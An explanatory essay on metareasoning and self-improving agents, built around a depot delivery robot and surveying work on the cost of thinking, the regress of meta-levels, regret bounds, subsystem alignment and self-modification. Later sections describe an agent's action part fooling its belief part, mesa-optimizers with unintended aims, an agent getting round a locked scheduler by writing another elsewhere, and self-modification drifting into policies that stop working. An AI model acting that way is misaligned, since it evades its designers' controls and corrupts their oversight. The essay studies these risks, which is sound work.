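Equal shares give the best guarantee of this kind. If the robot took only one search step for every ten planning steps, it would waste at most a tenth of its planning time on a hopeless search. But if a better planner was there to find, it would do ten steps of slow planning for each step of search and might spend eleven times the best total. With ten search steps for every planning step, it might spend eleven times the best total on a hopeless search. (Hutter's program also searches without knowing its chances, but its shares are fixed and it never stops.)

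The rule is useful only to a robot that knows very little. If the robot knows that its chance of success is 5 per cent and that it has 1,000 routes left, the search is worth at most 49.5 million steps, but under the rule the robot could use a billion.

Each condition can also fail. The robot searches in short turns between other work, but some searches may succeed only in an uninterrupted afternoon. There may also be several better planners, the first twice as fast as the present one and the next fifty times as fast. The guarantee covers a search for one particular planner. If the robot stops at the first, it may miss most of the possible gain.

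Delay usually does harm in the depot. The rule doubles an hour of planning, so the hospital gets its parcels an hour late every morning until the search succeeds. The guarantee limits how many steps the robot spends but not how many parcels are late. An agent with a predator nearby might not survive an extra hour of planning.

If the robot has several methods, it could match the time it spends searching for a better planner to the time it spends planning, and do the same for sorting. The guarantee then holds for each method, and so for the total, as long as changing one method doesn't affect how long the others take.

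Competing ideas for the same method are harder to deal with. If the robot has ten ideas for a planner, only one of which works, and gives them equal turns, only one in ten steps of search advances the right idea. It could need up to twenty times as much search as a robot that knew which idea was right.

An agent may not be able to choose which idea to work on by scoring each one separately and taking the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that in general no such scores exist for choosing computations. In their example, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability. Finding out the true value of either lowers the agent's final utility by 0.2. The agent should investigate A first if a third option, whose value is known, is very poor, but B first if that option is worth 1. A and B are the same in both cases, so scores based on each alone can't give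 the right order in both.

### Learning what thinking is worth

An agent may be able to learn the chances of a gain from experience. Schut and Wooldridge describe a robot courier, studied by Boddy and Dean in the 1980s, that had to deliver packages as quickly as possible. It divided its thinking time between choosing the order of its stops and finding paths between them. The program for each task could be stopped at any moment and still give an answer, and its answers improved with time. Boddy and Dean collected statistics on how good each program's answers were after different running times, and called these statistics a *performance profile*. The courier could then give each slice of thinking time to whichever program would gain more from it. Boddy and Dean proved that their scheduling method is optimal if extra time brings smaller and smaller gains and the value of one answer doesn't depend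 on the others.

Callaway and colleagues had a program learn the value of computation by practice. The benefit of a computation is usually at least what it would be if the agent acted immediately afterwards, as in the single-step assumption, and at most the value of perfect information. Both bounds are easier to calculate than the benefit itself. The program estimates the value of a computation as a weighted average of such quantities, minus a multiple of the computation's cost, and learns the weights by trying different ones.

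In one test, the program had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, such as whether a share price would rise or fall. It gained 1 point for a correct prediction and lost 1 for a wrong one. Before predicting, it could consult up to 29 pieces of unreliable evidence, each of which took a fixed amount off its score. The program tried 500 sets of weights on 2,500 rounds each, and Callaway and colleagues then tested the best set on 3,000 new rounds. At every deduction tested, the program scored within 5.2 per cent of the best possible policy. It scored 6.8 to 35.8 per cent higher than the single-step rule wherever the best policy used more than one piece of evidence.

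When these quantities were fitted to the exact value of computation, their weights depended on how many points were deducted for each piece of evidence. Perfect information had the larger weight when the deduction was small. When the deduction was 0.1 points, its weight fell to zero and the single-step value equaled the exact value, because a second piece of evidence would rarely be worth another deduction.

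Callaway and colleagues took the idea from research on people. They cite Lieder and Griffiths (2017), among others, for the view that people learn to use features of the task and their current beliefs to predict how useful a way of thinking will be. They also mention that the chess computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it narrowly beat Garry Kasparov, who examined about three a second.

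De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied the value of computation to language models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. They scored each piece of reasoning by

increase in the log-probability of the correct answer − 0.1 × length of the reasoning

and measured length in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each training question. De Sabbata and colleagues kept those that scored above the average for that question and trained the model on them, and they repeated this for five rounds. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

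They compared this with a method that trains the model on any reasoning that leads to a correct answer, whatever its length. With a model of 8 billion parameters, reasoning averaged 146 tokens instead of 215, and accuracy was 63.5 per cent instead of 61.9. With a model of 3 billion, reasoning averaged 171 tokens instead of 223, and accuracy was 50.1 per cent instead of 47.4. The margins of error for accuracy overlap in both cases, so the evidence for shorter reasoning is stronger than the evidence for better answers. The models also learned to write less on questions that the original model could answer without reasoning, and the smaller model cut its reasoning by up to half.

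In these studies the agent learned from thousands of similar problems, and the training used the correct outcome of each to measure how much thinking had helped. The agent learned how long to use a method it already had. The robot has a performance profile for its current planner, but not for one that hasn't been written yet.

Automated machine learning is a little closer to the robot's problem. Its programs search for a good way to learn from a particular set of data. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes this search as meta-level work. One program, auto-sklearn, begins with the algorithms that did best on earlier data. Another, ML-Plan, decides when to stop exploring and re-examine its best candidates. Although the number of combinations may be enormous, these programs choose from algorithms and settings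 that their designers supplied, so they don't have to invent a new kind of algorithm.

Breese and Horvitz's program calculated probabilities in belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another. The calculation is much faster if the program first groups the facts well, but finding a good grouping takes time, and each network needs a new search. Breese and Horvitz recorded how much further searching shortened the calculation in randomly generated networks. Their program then used these records to decide, every half-second, whether to continue searching on a network it hadn't seen before.

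When the value of an answer fell slowly with time, a program that weighed whether to keep searching did slightly worse than one that always used the first grouping it found. It did better under some steeper penalties for delay, and equally well under strict deadlines. The first grouping was usually so good that further searching could add little, and the records had shown this in advance.

The robot could keep similar records of its searches for better methods, but it would have far fewer searches to record. If one of twenty searches has succeeded so far, 5 per cent is a reasonable first guess for the next. But one success in twenty could easily happen if the true chance were 2 per cent or 15 per cent. The past searches may also be a poor guide to the next one, because they may have been for a different kind of method, such as sorting routines, and the robot may already have made the easiest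 improvements.

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on how many routes are left. If a search takes as much effort as four routes, any chance from 2 to 15 per cent is enough to justify it when 1,000 routes are left, but not when only ten are. With fifty routes left, the search is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 8 per cent, and twenty past searches are too few for the robot to know whether it is.

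## Where the regress of meta-levels stops

The robot's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of success came from its records of past searches, which some program had classified as similar enough to the next search to count. If the robot has never compared this program with another way of making estimates, the program belongs to what nostalgebraist called the robot's boundary.

He argued that any justification an agent gives for how it spent its effort ends at a procedure of this kind. Suppose a customer asks the robot why it spent Monday afternoon looking for a planner. The robot can answer that its scheduler gave the search four hours. It follows that scheduler because the scheduler did better than two others in a trial last spring. It relies on the trial because it had once compared several ways of running trials. It has no such reason for the way it made that comparison, and can only reply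 that it is doing its best.

He gave the example of a business that reviews each finished project and also reviews how it conducts those reviews. It never examines this second kind of review, so that review is in its boundary. It could start to, but only with another procedure that it hasn't examined.

He thought an agent should trust the procedures at its boundary less than anything else it uses. It has checked them least, and whenever it examined an earlier boundary it found something to improve. These outermost procedures are also likely to be the crudest, because they have to cover the most and the agent has to spend resources on every level below before it can think about the next one.

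A chain of tests could also be circular, with the scheduler choosing which trials to run and the robot using the results to decide which scheduler to keep. Limited resources rule out an endless chain but not a circular one. An untested procedure also isn't necessarily bad. The robot's way of making estimates might be the best there is, even though the robot has no grounds for saying so.

This is why nostalgebraist worried that the embedded agency programme might leave theorists with only the observation that it is possible to do better or worse. He made an exception for very simple worlds. A gambler who knew for certain that the world contained only a row of slot machines might work out, once and for all, the best way to play.

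### The regress in economics

Economists had the same problem with models of people who find it costly to think. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with a question that the statistician Leonard Savage asked in 1967. When someone bets on a remote digit of π, calculating the digit may cost more than the prize is worth. Savage wondered whether expected utility theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

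A common answer was to assume that people choose imperfect actions because they use the best decision procedure, given the time and effort that thinking takes. But if finding the best action is too hard, finding the best procedure may be too hard as well. An economist could assume instead that people choose the best procedure for choosing procedures, but the same objection applies.

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, points out that such a regress can be harmless. If every level above the third recommends what the third recommends, there is no need to go beyond the third. The regress is a problem only if the recommendations never stop changing at higher levels.

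He gives an example in which they don't, adapted from a more abstract framework in Mongin and Walliser (1988), in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*. A firm wants a rule that gives the most profitable level of output for each possible wage. It pays programmers the same wage to work out the rule, and the first calculation leaves out their pay. Mongin assumes that a rule costs more if it contains more distinct decisions. The regress then goes as follows:

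1. The most profitable rule sets a different output for each of several wages, such as 100 units when the wage is 20 and 80 units when it is 25.
2. Once the firm counts the cost of the rule, it does better at a wage of 20 with the simple rule "always produce 100". This gives the same output and costs less.
3. But at a wage of 25 it needs a different simple rule, so it now has a rule for choosing simple rules. This also contains several decisions, and the second calculation left out its cost.
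4. When the firm counts that cost too, something simpler replaces the rule for choosing rules, and so on without end.

No calculation in the series includes its own cost. Mongin concludes that optimising is sometimes irrational, because the principle gives a different answer when the firm also applies it to its own use of the principle. He acknowledges that this result depends on the assumptions, particularly that one wage affects the costs at every level.

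### What Lipman proves

Lipman reaches a more favourable conclusion by asking what an economist must include in a description of the agent. In his example, the agent can take $100 or choose an option that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime.

The description must therefore include what the agent thinks the second option might pay and ways of finding out, such as using a calculator. If the agent doesn't know whether the calculator can handle 500 digits, the description must also include that uncertainty and any ways of resolving it, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each new option can bring new uncertainty, which can in turn bring more options.

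Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a *fixed point*, where the list of options already contains every way the agent could resolve its uncertainty about the options on the list. Going through the levels one by one, even forever, isn't generally enough. For example, a procedure might do one computation from every level in turn. No numbered level contains that procedure, and the agent may be uncertain about it too.

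He therefore continues the series past all the finite numbers, using the infinite numbers of set theory, and proves that it always reaches a fixed point. The proof requires a limit on how many aspects of its uncertainty an agent can learn about from one computation, though this limit can be infinite. Under stricter conditions, including a limit on the number of computations, the ordinary endless series is enough.

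At the fixed point, the economist has described all the agent's options as the agent sees them. Lipman argues that the agent must then choose the option it thinks best, since nothing else could explain its choice. So the economist can consistently describe an agent as limited and as choosing the procedure it thinks best.

The economist, not the agent, goes through the infinite series to find the right description. The agent in the third parable mistakenly went through the levels itself, though the theorem gives it no reason to.

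The theorem also doesn't show how to construct the description, and it takes the agent's first impressions of its options as given. Lipman allows that these could be completely wrong. If the robot has a strong and mistaken impression that every search for a planner will fail, it will never search, and not searching will count as its best option. In nostalgebraist's terms, those first impressions are part of the boundary. Lipman adds that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure, so some uncertainty remains even at the fixed point.

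### What another level costs

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, present the regress as an argument against using reasoning about reasoning to define bounded rationality. Suppose an agent can't afford to find the policy with the highest utility, U. It might look instead for the policy with the highest value of

U′ = U − C

where C is the cost of evaluating the policy. But this is another problem of finding a maximum. Working out U′ has its own cost, C′, which the formula leaves out. If the agent subtracts C′, it has a third problem with a further cost.

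Ortega and colleagues add that the problem at each level is typically harder than the one below. They don't prove this, and it is more plausible when the agent needs the best way to divide its effort than when an acceptable way will do. With 1,000 routes left, for example, the robot could tell that a search was worthwhile by multiplying three rough figures, which is far easier than designing a planner.

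One solution removes the decision about when to stop. The agent tries to find the best policy until something interrupts it, then uses what it has. It never weighs the quality of a policy against the effort of finding it, though it may look to an observer as if it had. In one version, the agent looks at policies in random order and takes the first that passes a test of quality. Someone still has to decide how strict the test is and which policies the agent is likely to see first.

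Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that three metareasoning problems are computationally hard. In the first, an agent divides its time among several tasks. In the second, it decides which of several actions to investigate before choosing one. In the third, it chooses a series of tests to find out what situation it is in.

Their example of the first problem is a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities. Orders arrive by midnight and the trucks need their routes by five. The company already has a usable set of routes for each city, but a computer can improve any of them. The company knows exactly how much any amount of computing would save in each city.

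With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third. The extra hour changes the whole plan because most of the savings from the third city's routes come late.

Conitzer and Sandholm show that this problem is as hard as choosing the most valuable set of objects that fits in a bag. Some tasks bring no gain until the computer has worked on them for a while, so the company must choose which ones are worth starting. With three tasks there are eight possible selections, and with forty there are about a trillion. The problem is *NP-complete*, so no known method solves every case quickly, and a method that did would also quickly solve many other problems that most researchers believe to be hard.

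The problem is easy if extra time always brings diminishing gains, as it did for Boddy and Dean's courier. But a search for a new planner may save nothing in its first three hours and then save fifty-eight minutes a day after the fourth. A robot that has to choose among several such searches therefore has a harder problem.

In the depot, the difficulty may still be manageable. If the robot divides five hours among ten searches in whole minutes, and knows what each would gain, it can build a table of the best results in about 450,000 steps. Conitzer and Sandholm acknowledge that such shortcuts may exist for the first problem. The other two problems are hard because the agent doesn't know what its thinking will reveal. Conitzer and Sandholm list algorithms for "meta-metareasoning" among the directions for further research, and don't regard their results as an argument against reasoning about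 reasoning.

### Proposed stopping points

In daily life, people do stop asking how to decide. Lin (2014) sees the problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop.

The commenter who defended a single procedure suggested that an agent could add levels until the returns diminish. Data scientists do something like this. A learning program has settings that affect how well it learns, and a second program often searches for good ones. The second program has settings too, but people rarely use a third program to choose them, because they expect little improvement from it and each added level multiplies the number of trials. If every level tries ten versions of the level below, three levels need 1,000 trials.

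The commenter conceded that nobody can prove that returns diminish. The expectation that they do is based on experience, and the procedure that formed it is in the boundary. In the first two parables, the agent found something better almost immediately each time it went up a level, so its experience would have led it to continue.

The robot sometimes has a better reason to stop. Once its new planner takes only 90 seconds, further work on planning speed, at any level, can save at most 90 seconds each morning. With fifty mornings left, that comes to 75 minutes, so another four-hour search would take longer than it could save, however well the robot conducted it. The robot can know this without trusting its search procedure, though it does have to trust its estimate of how many mornings are left. The limit doesn't apply to other gains, such as shorter routes.

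Evolution or a designer could also set the top level. The commenter compared an agent's choice of where to stop to something already settled by the selection pressures that shaped the agent. On this account the choice isn't arbitrary, because agents that stopped at worse points did less well. But selection tests procedures only in past conditions, and a rule that helped animals survive among predators may work badly for a robot in a depot. If a human designer chose the top level, that choice needs its own justification, and nostalgebraist was asking whether designers could give one.

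A fixed top level might also fail to control what the robot does. In another discussion, one participant observed that an agent can treat a change to its own code as an ordinary question about the world. If a designer locks the robot's scheduler but lets the robot write programs for the office computer, the robot could write a second scheduler there and act on its output. Another participant replied that a strong enough top level would permit only lower levels that followed its decisions. That requires the top level to predict what the lower levels will do.

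### A level that improves itself

One suggestion was to turn the levels into a loop, on the idea that programs for improving programs soon start to look alike. The robot could let the third program improve both the second and itself, instead of writing a fourth to improve the third. This avoids endless levels, but the third program then evaluates its own replacement.

Suppose the program scores every change by how much processor time it saves, without counting late parcels. It will select replacements that save more processor time, and taking account of late parcels won't improve a replacement's score. Repeating the loop any number of times could therefore leave the mistake in place. The loop does better with faults that show up in the program's own score, such as wasted processor time.

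Lu's proof that editing the improver never extends what an agent can compute also covers such loops. The proof works because a single fixed program, given the same outside resources, can simulate the agent step by step, including each change to the improver. The result holds for any finite number of meta-levels, and the agent needn't limit the number of revisions in advance, as long as it eventually answers each question.

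So no such agent can correctly decide, for every program that uses the same resources, whether the program will ever stop. Adding another level doesn't change this, so the reason to add one has to be some other gain, such as speed. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores answers in a table it keeps extending, which lets it answer more and more questions quickly.

Another participant thought that an agent could sometimes escape the regress with an algorithm that approximates the result of going up forever, but added that one could then ask for a better approximation. Lu's paper includes a related difficulty about when to stop. A program that may change its answers, but must eventually settle on each one, can eventually give the right answer about whether another program will ever stop. It answers "no" while the other program runs and changes to "yes" if that program stops. The final answer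 is always right, but no algorithm can always tell whether a "no" is final, even though each answer changes at most once. A rule such as stopping after five rounds without improvement may work well in the depot, but it can't be reliable everywhere.

### A fixed core with a guarantee

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, proposed keeping part of the agent fixed and proving that this part is good enough. In her *Turing reinforcement learning*, the agent has a core and an envelope. The core learns from rewards using an algorithm that never changes. The envelope is a computer on which the core can run programs. The core treats the envelope as part of its environment, though it starts out knowing more about the envelope than about the rest, and it learns to use the envelope's computing power well.

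If the robot were built this way, its planners would run in the envelope. The core would learn from experience when it was worth running the slow planner or looking for another. Kosoy identified the core with nostalgebraist's boundary and expected a *regret bound* to justify the core.

An agent's regret is the reward it misses by not having followed the best policy in some comparison class from the start. If that policy would have earned 1,000 points over a hundred days and the agent earned 900, its regret is 100. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on this loss. Suppose regret after T days is never more than 10 × √T. The agent could then lose up to 100 points in its first hundred days, an average of one a day. Over 10,000 days it could lose up to 1,000 points, an average of a tenth of a point a day.

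The core can't contain a complete model of the world, so Kosoy used *incomplete models*, which describe some patterns and leave the rest unspecified. The robot might learn that the tunnel is slow when it rains without having any model of the weather. It would start with patterns simple enough for the core and use them to reach more complicated ones, taking into account how much computing this takes.

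This is a serious answer to the boundary argument, because it offers a proof about a procedure the agent has never tested against alternatives. The robot doesn't need to experiment with different cores if a mathematician has shown that this one can't do much worse than the best policy in a large class. But the proof depends on which models the designer includes and how the designer weights them. A bound that allows 100 points of loss in the first hundred days is also of little use to an agent that a predator may kill on the third day. Kosoy described what the bounds should achieve for the whole system, but that description is more a research programme than a finished result.

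### Using all of one's present judgement

The commenter also cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. Yudkowsky argues that a person who doubts their own reasoning can examine it only with the mind they have. He says they should use everything they now know and believe, including what they know about how minds go wrong, and shouldn't expect to find a foundation that needs no support.

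For the robot, this would mean that no level is the final authority. If the scheduler's choices look poor, the robot can check them against its trial records, its map and anything else relevant. It can then use the improved scheduler to check the records. This is better than settling on three levels and choosing blindly at the fourth, because a mistake at any level may conflict with something the robot knows.

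But the advice doesn't distinguish between good and bad agents. A robot with poor judgement can also examine itself with all the judgement it has and be satisfied with the result. Lipman's agent is in a similar position, since it always chooses what seems best to it. So the advice doesn't remove nostalgebraist's worry about how theorists could compare agents.

Someone outside the robot can start from different assumptions. If the depot's manager notices that the robot never counts late parcels, the manager has found a fault that the robot's own tests would miss. The manager's judgement has limits too, but it may not have the same gaps. Nostalgebraist's argument rules out a complete justification for either of them, but not partial checks like this one.

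### Fixed foundations and fast heuristics

Abram Demski replied that the boundary contains two very different things, which he called floors and ceilings. He and other participants went on to use those words in different ways, so this section uses more descriptive names. *Fixed foundations* are what all the agent's reasoning rests on, such as the axioms of set theory or the rules of probability. *Fast heuristics* are the quick judgements the agent makes without first considering how to make them.

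The robot's rules of arithmetic are a fixed foundation. Its scheduler uses a fast heuristic to guess that the planner needs more attention than the sorting routine. The robot could think about which method to examine first, but it would have to choose where to begin without further thought.

Demski's example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its neural networks quickly suggest moves and judge positions, while a slower search looks ahead through possible lines of play. The networks are fast heuristics that the program can improve easily and often by comparing their judgements with the search results. The search depends on a model of the game, including which moves are legal, and this model is a fixed foundation. A mistake in the model would mislead the search and then the networks, but a bad change to the networks would not change the model.

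So changing fast heuristics is relatively safe, and changing foundations is relatively dangerous. Demski thought the theoretical barriers differ too. An agent that wants to justify its foundations runs into problems of self-reference, such as the Löbian obstacle. With fast heuristics, the barrier is limited computing power, and no agent can expect to have a perfect set. The division may be less clear in people than in AlphaGo. One participant reported that quick reactions and deliberate reflection seemed to influence each other, and that some shifts of mood or decision seemed beyond the reach of any reasoning.

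Demski pointed out that a theory can offer general guarantees for fast heuristics. Logical induction tracks which heuristics are useful in such a way that, in one sense, the agent needs no further level to check the tracking. But Demski called it "the agent that gets eaten in your parable," because it is far too slow for a real agent to use.

Nostalgebraist answered that he was mainly interested in fast heuristics as real agents have them. Every bounded agent needs some, so a theory of embedded rationality has to explain what it is to have good ones. He thought that such a theory must itself be fast, or at least yield rules fast enough to use. Otherwise each use of a heuristic would need a slow justification, and the agent could never catch up. If the robot made 1,000 quick judgements a day and took a minute to check each one, the checks would take almost seventeen hours. The robot couldn't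 justify what it did, though a stronger agent might be able to. He therefore expected "an impractically slow but working version of the theory" to be a contradiction in terms.

That claim is too strong if it means that no slow method can support a fast one. The robot doesn't have to check every judgement. If it checks one in a hundred, it needs only ten minutes a day, and it can use the results to correct the heuristic for all later cases. AlphaGo's slow search improves its fast networks in much the same way. But these checks support the heuristic only in cases like the ones the robot has sampled. They also don't show whether one in a hundred is the right number or which heuristic to check first, and a robot with parcels waiting has to decide both quickly.

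## Whether local improvements add up

Suppose the robot searches for a better planner at the right time and finds one that is a hundred times faster. The robot as a whole speeds up much less. Say it computes for 150 minutes a day, with 60 minutes for planning, 60 for sorting and 30 for everything else. The new planner cuts planning to 36 seconds and the total to 90.6 minutes, which makes the robot about 1.66 times faster.

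This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a method takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Even a planner that took no time would make this robot only 1.67 times faster. After the change, planning takes less than 1 per cent of the robot's computing time, so the robot should improve its sorting next.

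If the robot also makes sorting a hundred times faster, the day's computing falls to 31.2 minutes, and the robot is 4.8 times as fast as it was at the start. Each change saves 59.4 minutes, whichever the robot makes first, so the minutes saved add up exactly.

Local improvements add up only if changing one method leaves the work of the others unchanged. Often a change to one method does alter the work of the others, and its effect can then be much larger than that method's share of the running time suggests. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits itself at night, after the day's tasks. The useful edit changed how the agent began its written replies. Replies that began by restating what "the user" wanted exceeded the length limit far more often than replies that began by naming the goal. When the limit cut a reply short, the end of that reply went into the next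 prompt as the action the agent had taken, which made the next reply more likely to exceed the limit too. After the edit, fewer replies began by restating what "the user" wanted, and the agent used about 8 per cent fewer tokens per episode.

### When a better part makes the whole worse

Improving one method can also make an agent worse overall because of how its methods interact. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a deliberately crude agent made of two parts. One part tries to form accurate beliefs, and the other chooses actions and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the part that chooses actions becomes much more capable than the part that forms beliefs, it may try to fool the belief-forming part.

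Demski and Garrabrant admit that it isn't very realistic to treat the parts as separate agents with their own goals. But the same thing can happen in the depot even if no part has a motive. Suppose the planner picks the route with the shortest estimated time, and a separate method makes the estimates. The estimates are good except for one route in a thousand, where the method overlooks a flight of steps and gives a time twenty minutes too short.

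The old planner compares ten routes, so on ninety-nine mornings out of a hundred it finds no such route. The new one compares 100,000 and finds about a hundred. If the other routes take within a few minutes of one another, the route with the shortest estimate will almost certainly be one of that hundred. The robot now gets stuck at a flight of steps nearly every morning, even though the planner is better at finding the lowest estimate and the estimates are as accurate as before.

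A design has *robustness to relative scale* if it doesn't depend on its parts being about equally capable. Demski and Garrabrant give generative adversarial networks as an example of a design that can lack this robustness. One neural network produces imitations, such as pictures of faces, and a second tries to tell them from real examples. Each learns from its results against the other. If one becomes too strong, training can fail because neither has anything left to learn from. For example, if the second network rejects every imitation with complete confidence, the first can't learn which attempts were closer.

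Piecemeal modification is especially likely to upset this kind of balance because it makes one method more capable while leaving the others unchanged. A wholesale change could replace the planner and the estimator together, but it would introduce many more untested parts at once. A careful robot that works piecemeal could improve the estimator first, but only if it knows that the planner depends on the estimator, which testing planners alone wouldn't reveal.

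Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other *subsystem alignment*. They don't think an agent can avoid the problem by giving every part the agent's whole goal. An agent that builds houses may need a part that works on stairs. That part shouldn't care about stairs alone, but if it had to consider everything that matters about a house, the agent would contain a second house-builder. Similarly, a planner that weighed sorting, scheduling and customers' sleep would duplicate the whole robot.

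They think this might not be very difficult for parts that people design themselves. They worry more about parts that an agent finds by trial and error, as the robot does when it searches for a planner. A search through a rich enough set of programs may find one that itself pursues some aim, which they call a *mesa-optimizer*. That aim has to be helpful in the cases the search examines, but it needn't match the aim of the search. A search for something that makes pizza may find something that aims to knead dough. A planner that the robot chose on last month's addresses might be a program for staying on main roads, which would do well until the depot took on customers in the villages.

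### How small errors of choice can grow

An agent might avoid all these conflicts and still get worse over a long series of changes. Everitt and colleagues ruled this out for an agent that always chooses perfectly. Tětek and colleagues use the same model, in which the agent picks both an action and its next policy at every step, but they allow its choices to be slightly imperfect.

The agent in their model earns between 0 and 1 point at each step. A discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes each step's points count γ times as much as the previous step's. The most an agent can expect from any step onwards is therefore 1/(1 − γ), or 10 points if γ is 0.9. Tětek and colleagues consider four kinds of imperfection and calculate the largest loss from each. With one step a day and some small errors, the limits are as follows:

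| Imperfection | Size of the error | Largest loss | Does the limit grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses options that are slightly worse than the best | Up to 0.01 points of total value | 0.01 on day 1, all 10 by day 67 | Yes |
| Its utility function is slightly wrong | Up to 0.01 points a day | 0.2 out of 10 | No |
| Its beliefs are slightly wrong | Up to 0.01 in any probability | 1.65 out of 10 | No |
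| It discounts the future too heavily | 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 8.5 out of 20 | No |

The loss on a given day is the part of the value still available from that day onwards that the agent will miss. For an agent that chooses imperfectly, with errors of up to ε,

largest loss at step t = the smaller of ε / γ^(t−1) and 1 / (1 − γ)

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.1 on day 23 and 1 on day 45. It reaches its ceiling of 10 on day 67, when the agent may have lost all the value that remained.

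Discounting explains the growth. On the first day, everything the robot could earn from day 67 onwards is worth at most 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0095 points. A robot that works perfectly for 66 days and then never makes another delivery therefore falls short of the best possible total by less than 0.01. If the robot's choices can fall short of the best by that much, it may choose this future. Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of such policies, each adopting the next, to prove that the loss can come close to the limit.

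A robot that couldn't modify itself, and whose choices were within 0.01 of the best in every situation, would still lose no more than 0.01 on day 67. The robot that modifies itself was nearly perfect as judged on the first day, but by day 67 it may be running a policy that is no longer nearly perfect.

Errors from imperfect knowledge don't compound in this way as long as the agent chooses perfectly given what it believes. Suppose the robot's map has some wrong travel times, and each day it picks the best policy according to that same map. On day 67 it makes mistakes of the same kind and size as on day 1. These mistakes can be serious, as the table shows, but self-modification doesn't add to them.

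Whether the growing loss matters depends on why the robot discounts. If its makers care that little about day 67, they have lost almost nothing. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to use discounting for convenience, for example because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. The makers may then care about day 67 as much as about day 1. A γ closer to 1 only delays the problem. At 0.99 the ceiling is 100 points, and the limit reaches it on day 918.

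These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do this badly. Their agent has no special knowledge of its own errors, and they ask whether an agent that could reason about its imperfection would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, such knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

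The result's meaning is less clear for a robot that replaces one method at a time, since the agent in the model can adopt any policy at any step without penalty. The limit also covers agents with fewer options, so a robot that can replace only its planner never loses more than the formula allows. But it could lose that much by changing a single file, for example by installing a planner that works for 66 days and returns empty routes from then on. Penalizing each change wouldn't rule this out, because a penalty late in the robot's life also counts for very little on the first day.

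The methods that the robot hasn't changed may protect it. If the scheduler checks every evening that the parcels went out, it can restore the old planner after day 67, and the robot loses only one day's deliveries. Nothing in the model can do this, because the policy that stops delivering also chooses the next policy. The model also has no people who could correct the agent. So piecemeal modification is safer than the worst case suggests, but only while the robot keeps a sound method for checking the others.

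### Changes that outrun the evidence

The robot's scheduler can restore a bad planner only if it can tell that the planner is bad. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study agents whose changes all look good on the available evidence but eventually leave them unable to learn from it. They sort changes into five kinds, which they call axes:

- *Algorithmic* changes affect how the agent learns, such as the size of its corrections or when it stops.
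- *Representational* changes affect which predictors it can express. A predictor is a rule that gives an answer for every case, such as whether the tunnel will be slow at a particular time of day.
- *Architectural* changes affect how information passes between its parts.
- *Substrate* changes affect the machine and memory it runs on.
- *Metacognitive* changes affect the rule by which it selects and approves other changes.

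The main example is a learner that uses a polynomial to divide a line into positive and negative stretches. In the depot, the line could be the hours of the day, with positive stretches for the times when the tunnel is slow. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so degree 1 can represent a single change from clear to slow, and degree 2 can represent a rush hour that begins and ends. The learner can choose among several ways of fitting the polynomial, and it can raise the degree by one whenever that improves its score.

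Raising the polynomial's degree gives the learner a larger set of possible predictors, while changing the fitting method leaves the set the same. The larger set always fits past records at least as well, so a robot that scores itself partly on fit may keep raising the degree. At degree 29, the learner can perfectly fit any record of thirty different times of day, even one made up by tossing coins, so such a fit is no guide to whether the tunnel will be slow tomorrow.

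Statisticians measure this flexibility by the *VC dimension* of a set of predictors, which is the largest number of cases for which the set contains a predictor to match each possible combination of answers. The polynomials of degree 29 have a VC dimension of 30.

Wang and colleagues consider the set of all predictors the agent could reach through any series of changes it would approve. They call this set *learnable* if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to find a predictor nearly as good as the best in the set, whatever distribution the examples come from. They prove that the set is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. As they acknowledge, this is a standard theorem about a fixed set of predictors. They add its application to the set created by the agent's own rule for approving changes.

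This matters for piecemeal modification because limiting each step doesn't limit the whole series. Suppose the robot considers only one predictor at a time. A set with one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, the lowest possible. But if the robot can keep replacing its predictor with any other, it can eventually reach every predictor, and the set of all predictors isn't learnable.

An agent outside the boundary loses a guarantee that holds for every possible pattern, but it may still learn well in practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts.

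A change that saves resources can also remove the guarantee. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that has to find the whole number at which the answer changes from "no" to "yes". An ordinary computer can learn this easily. If the learner moves to a machine with a fixed number of memory states, it has fewer states than possible answers, so it must confuse some of them. A robot that deleted most of its records to free up memory could harm itself in a similar way.

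### The two-gate rule

To keep the agent on the safe side of the boundary, Wang and colleagues suggest that it approve a change only if the change passes two tests:

1. *Validation.* The new predictor's measured error, on data that the agent didn't use for training, must be lower than the old one's by at least 2e + τ. Here e is the largest measurement error to expect, and τ is the smallest real gain that the agent wants from a change.
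2. *Capacity.* Every predictor that the change makes available must belong to a set that the designer fixed in advance. This set must have a limited VC dimension, which can be higher if there are more training examples.

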